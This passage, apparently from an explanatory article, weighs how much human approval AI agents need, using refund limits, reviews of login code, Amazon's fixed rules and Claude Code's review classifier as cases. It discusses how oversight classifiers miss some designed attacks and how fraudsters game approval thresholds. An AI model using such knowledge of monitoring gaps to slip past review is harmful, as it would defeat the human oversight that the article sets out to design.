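Fraudsters create a different problem, because they can choose the amount. Once they learn that the limit is $333, they will ask for $330. If 5% of the requests between $300 and $333 are then false, reviewing them saves more than it costs. Lowering the limit to $300 would only move the fraud to $299. The shop can instead send a random half of the requests just below the limit to a person, so that fraudsters can't rely on any amount in that range to avoid review. The 30-day total deals with customers who split a claim into smaller ones.

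The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $200 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $4 million, because both cost $4 on average, but the larger loss could put the shop out of business. A company can require approval for any action that could cost more than it can afford, however unlikely the loss. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing how much human review an agent needs, and the method allows for a separate cap on severe losses.

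If an action is easy to undo, staff can check it afterwards instead of making the customer wait. That works for a voucher the shop can cancel, but money refunded to a customer's card is hard to get back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### Why authentication code needs review whatever the size

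A single refund can't cost the shop much more than its amount, so the amount is a sensible basis for a limit. The number of changed lines doesn't cap the damage from code in the same way. One line that exempts `/account` from the login check exposes every customer, while a new 2,000-line password system can be sound.

Suppose 0.5% of changes to login code contain a serious flaw, a specialist catches 40% of these flaws, and each review costs $75. The first review is worth its price if a missed flaw would cost the company more than $37,500. If a second specialist misses flaws independently of the first, she catches 40% of the remaining 60%, and her review is worth its price if a missed flaw would cost more than $62,500. A break-in that exposes customers' accounts could easily cost a large company more than that. A very small company might reasonably settle for one reviewer.

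Errors in code can also spread, because agents build later changes on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed:

$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

Here *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spreading, and *β* is how strongly errors spread. The formula applies when *h* is less than *c* and the result is between 0 and 1. If errors didn't spread, such actions wouldn't be worth reviewing. In the paper's example, *h* is a third of *c*, and spreading makes it worthwhile to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and doesn't estimate *β* from data.

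SECURITY still wastes time on spelling corrections. Software could confirm that a change affects only comments by removing the comments from both versions and comparing the rest. GitHub's path rule can't make that exception, so the shop would have to build and protect its own check. Two quick approvals are probably less work unless such changes are frequent.

### People approve the consequential actions

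The best argument for human approval is accountability. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, by a product manager at Yubico, argues that a company must be able to prove that a particular person approved a high-stakes action. The approver would touch a hardware key, which produces a signature valid only for that request. An attacker who has taken over the agent can't touch the key, and can't intercept the approval as easily as a text message.

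Yubico sells such keys, which make an approval hard to forge. A supervisor who approves everything can still touch a key as easily as she clicks a button, so in the formula a key leaves *d* unchanged for real approvals. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, by a technology chief at Extreme Networks, points out that a record of what an agent did reveals little about why.

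Amazon may have considered requiring more human approval after outages on its retail site. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, and said that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements false in its own statement. Because the rule is unconfirmed, it isn't evidence of what Amazon does or whether senior sign-off works.

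### Fixed rules replace most approvals

Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues against routine approval because it causes approval fatigue. The Next Web reports that he compares reviewers to emergency room staff. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms staff become less disciplined, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. He calls this normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal.

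Amazon's alternative has three layers. Fixed prohibitions rule out destructive actions, such as deleting whole servers. Each agent also has a maximum level of access, and within that limit Amazon generates a narrower policy for each task, based on what the user wants done. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Clubic reports Brandwine as saying that people still make the decisions, but that Amazon wants to spare them the unfair job of making the same one repeatedly.

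Software applies a refund limit the same way every time, which no supervisor can promise. But a fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw. A policy generated for each task can also be too broad if the request is dishonest, which was the danger of using Sapien's generated policies in a shop. Holding the person who deployed the agent responsible afterwards doesn't bring the money back, and she may have to answer for thousands of actions she never saw.

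Amazon's guidance for programmers doesn't go as far as Brandwine's argument might suggest. On its security blog, AWS still recommends that people approve pull requests, because agents can copy a flawed pattern into many projects before anyone notices. The law may also require human oversight. According to Clubic, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, with no exception for fast or repetitive work.

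Customers also need to check whether the rules work. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that customers should consider independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026).

### A second AI system reviews, and people see the exceptions

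Claude Code's auto mode is the main example of this approach. Unlike a human reviewer, its classifier doesn't get tired. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the keenest users adopted it first. Anthropic has also improved the classifier, and the share it missed of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

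Some dangerous commands still get past the classifier, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier may also do much worse on refunds, where the danger is a false story rather than a visibly destructive command.

Even a mediocre classifier can be worth using if it is cheap. Suppose one costs five cents per refund, flags 30% of the bad refunds and 5% of the good ones, and sends what it flags to a supervisor. Out of 1,000 refunds, she gets 55, which take her 4.6 hours to review. Six of them are bad, or one in nine instead of one in 50, which may help her stay alert. The figures below compare the three approaches if she catches 60% of the bad refunds she sees and *p* is still 2%. Each figure is the cost of review plus the average remaining loss, excluding the cost of wrong refusals.

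| | $50 refund | $250 refund | $1,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay automatically | $1.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Classifier, then a person if flagged | $1.09 | $4.37 | $16.67 |
| A person reviews every refund | $4.40 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

With these invented values, the shop should pay refunds automatically up to $75, use the classifier between $75 and about $444, and have a person review anything larger. The three positions can therefore be compatible. Their supporters mostly disagree about the middle of the range, and a shop can settle that only with its own figures.

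### How to adjust a limit

Many companies seem to loosen their limits without such figures. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article names no sponsor, but the one expert it quotes is a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for restricting access inside networks.

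A shop that wants to raise REFUND's limit from $100 to $200 can first run a trial. The old limit stays in force, while the policy service also checks every call against the new limit and only records the result. Supervisors still decide on refunds between $100 and $200, so the shop can see which refunds the agent would have paid but the supervisors refused. For a new agent with no record, the Extreme Networks article proposes a stricter start, in which the agent only makes suggestions.

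Since a supervisor may approve a bad refund, the shop should have someone thoroughly check a random sample of approved refunds, including those the agent paid on its own. The sample has to be random because customers rarely complain about getting too much money. It also has to be fairly large. Ten errors in 500 refunds suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.7%, which puts the break-even amount between about $180 and $670. Even if a sample of 100 refunds contains no errors, the true rate could still be 3%. Checking 500 refunds at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, or less than two hours a day over a month.

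The shop also needs to recheck a sample of the refunds that the policy or a supervisor refused. If it checks only for wrong payments, it will find only reasons to lower the limit. Besides planting bad requests to estimate *d*, the shop can work out the right answers to past cases without time pressure and compare them with what reviewers catch under their normal load, as Reid and colleagues suggest. They also recommend always leaving some decisions to people, so that reviewers don't lose the skill.

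A limit may fit the data used to choose it only by luck. In Chatrath and colleagues' method, the company picks the cheapest review policy that meets its target, then tests it unchanged on cases it didn't use to make the choice. A shop could choose its limit using June's refunds and test it on July's.

Raising the limit is itself a consequential action, so one person should propose it and another approve it. They should agree beforehand on an error rate at which they will restore the old limit. According to Observer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents. One of those people should also be responsible for the limit.

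The shop should repeat the audit when it changes the model behind the agent. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, tested agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A new model that makes no more mistakes than the old one may still need a different limit if its mistakes are harder to pick out.
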